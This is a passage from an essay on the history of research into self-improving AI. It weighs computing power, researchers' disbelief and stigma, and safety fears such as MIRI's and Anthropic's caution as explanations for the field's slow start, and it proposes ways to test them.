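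Architecture search gives similar evidence about computing power. It had existed since the 1980s, but became popular only after Zoph and Le showed what it could do with hundreds of processors. Methods that needed less computing power then let groups with a single processor take part, and the number of papers rose sharply. The search also produced an accuracy score that researchers could compare with earlier results, which made the work easy to publish. Researchers didn't have to change their minds about whether machines could design machines for any of this to happen.

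The AI Impacts surveys also fit this explanation, though less conclusively. Median answers to their questions about an intelligence explosion barely changed between 2016 and 2023, while interest in automating AI research grew. But most of the systems described here came after 2023, and opinions may have shifted since then.

Disbelief could still have made progress on self-improvement slower than the available tools allowed. If only a few researchers were willing to risk their reputations on the subject, some good ideas may have waited years for someone to try them. The interviewees' accounts of ridicule and funding make this plausible, but we can't tell from them how large the effect was, because a student who avoids a subject for the sake of her career leaves no record of the project she would have done.

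Fear that self-improving AI would work explains some recent decisions. Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 to build a self-improving AI, but he came to think this was too dangerous without a way to control the result. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep much of its new research private. Anthropic limited Claude Fable 5's ability to do AI research, and in June 2026 it called for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Los Angeles Times that autonomous self-improvement was "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". He also thinks AI companies are close to achieving it. Anyone who only counted who works on self-improvement would mistake such people for skeptics. However, their caution probably explains little of the earlier neglect of self-improvement, since few researchers before the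 2020s thought the danger was near.

Better evidence could separate these explanations. Funding agencies keep old grant applications and reviewers' comments, which would show whether reviewers rejected proposals as impossible, too expensive or unlikely to produce results. Historians could compare university groups that gained early access to powerful models with similar groups that got access later. If tools were the main constraint, the groups with early access would have started work on self-improvement sooner, whatever their members believed. Belief would appear to matter more if believers started sooner than skeptics who had the same access.

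The organizers of the 2026 workshop could test whether a lack of places to publish had held back research by asking contributors when they began their projects and whether they had tried to publish them elsewhere. Many old, rejected manuscripts would suggest that researchers had been interested all along but had nowhere to send their work. A survey could also ask researchers who avoid the subject whether they would take it up if someone solved the safety problems. This would identify those who hold back out of caution, because people who think self-improvement is impossible would have no reason to say yes.
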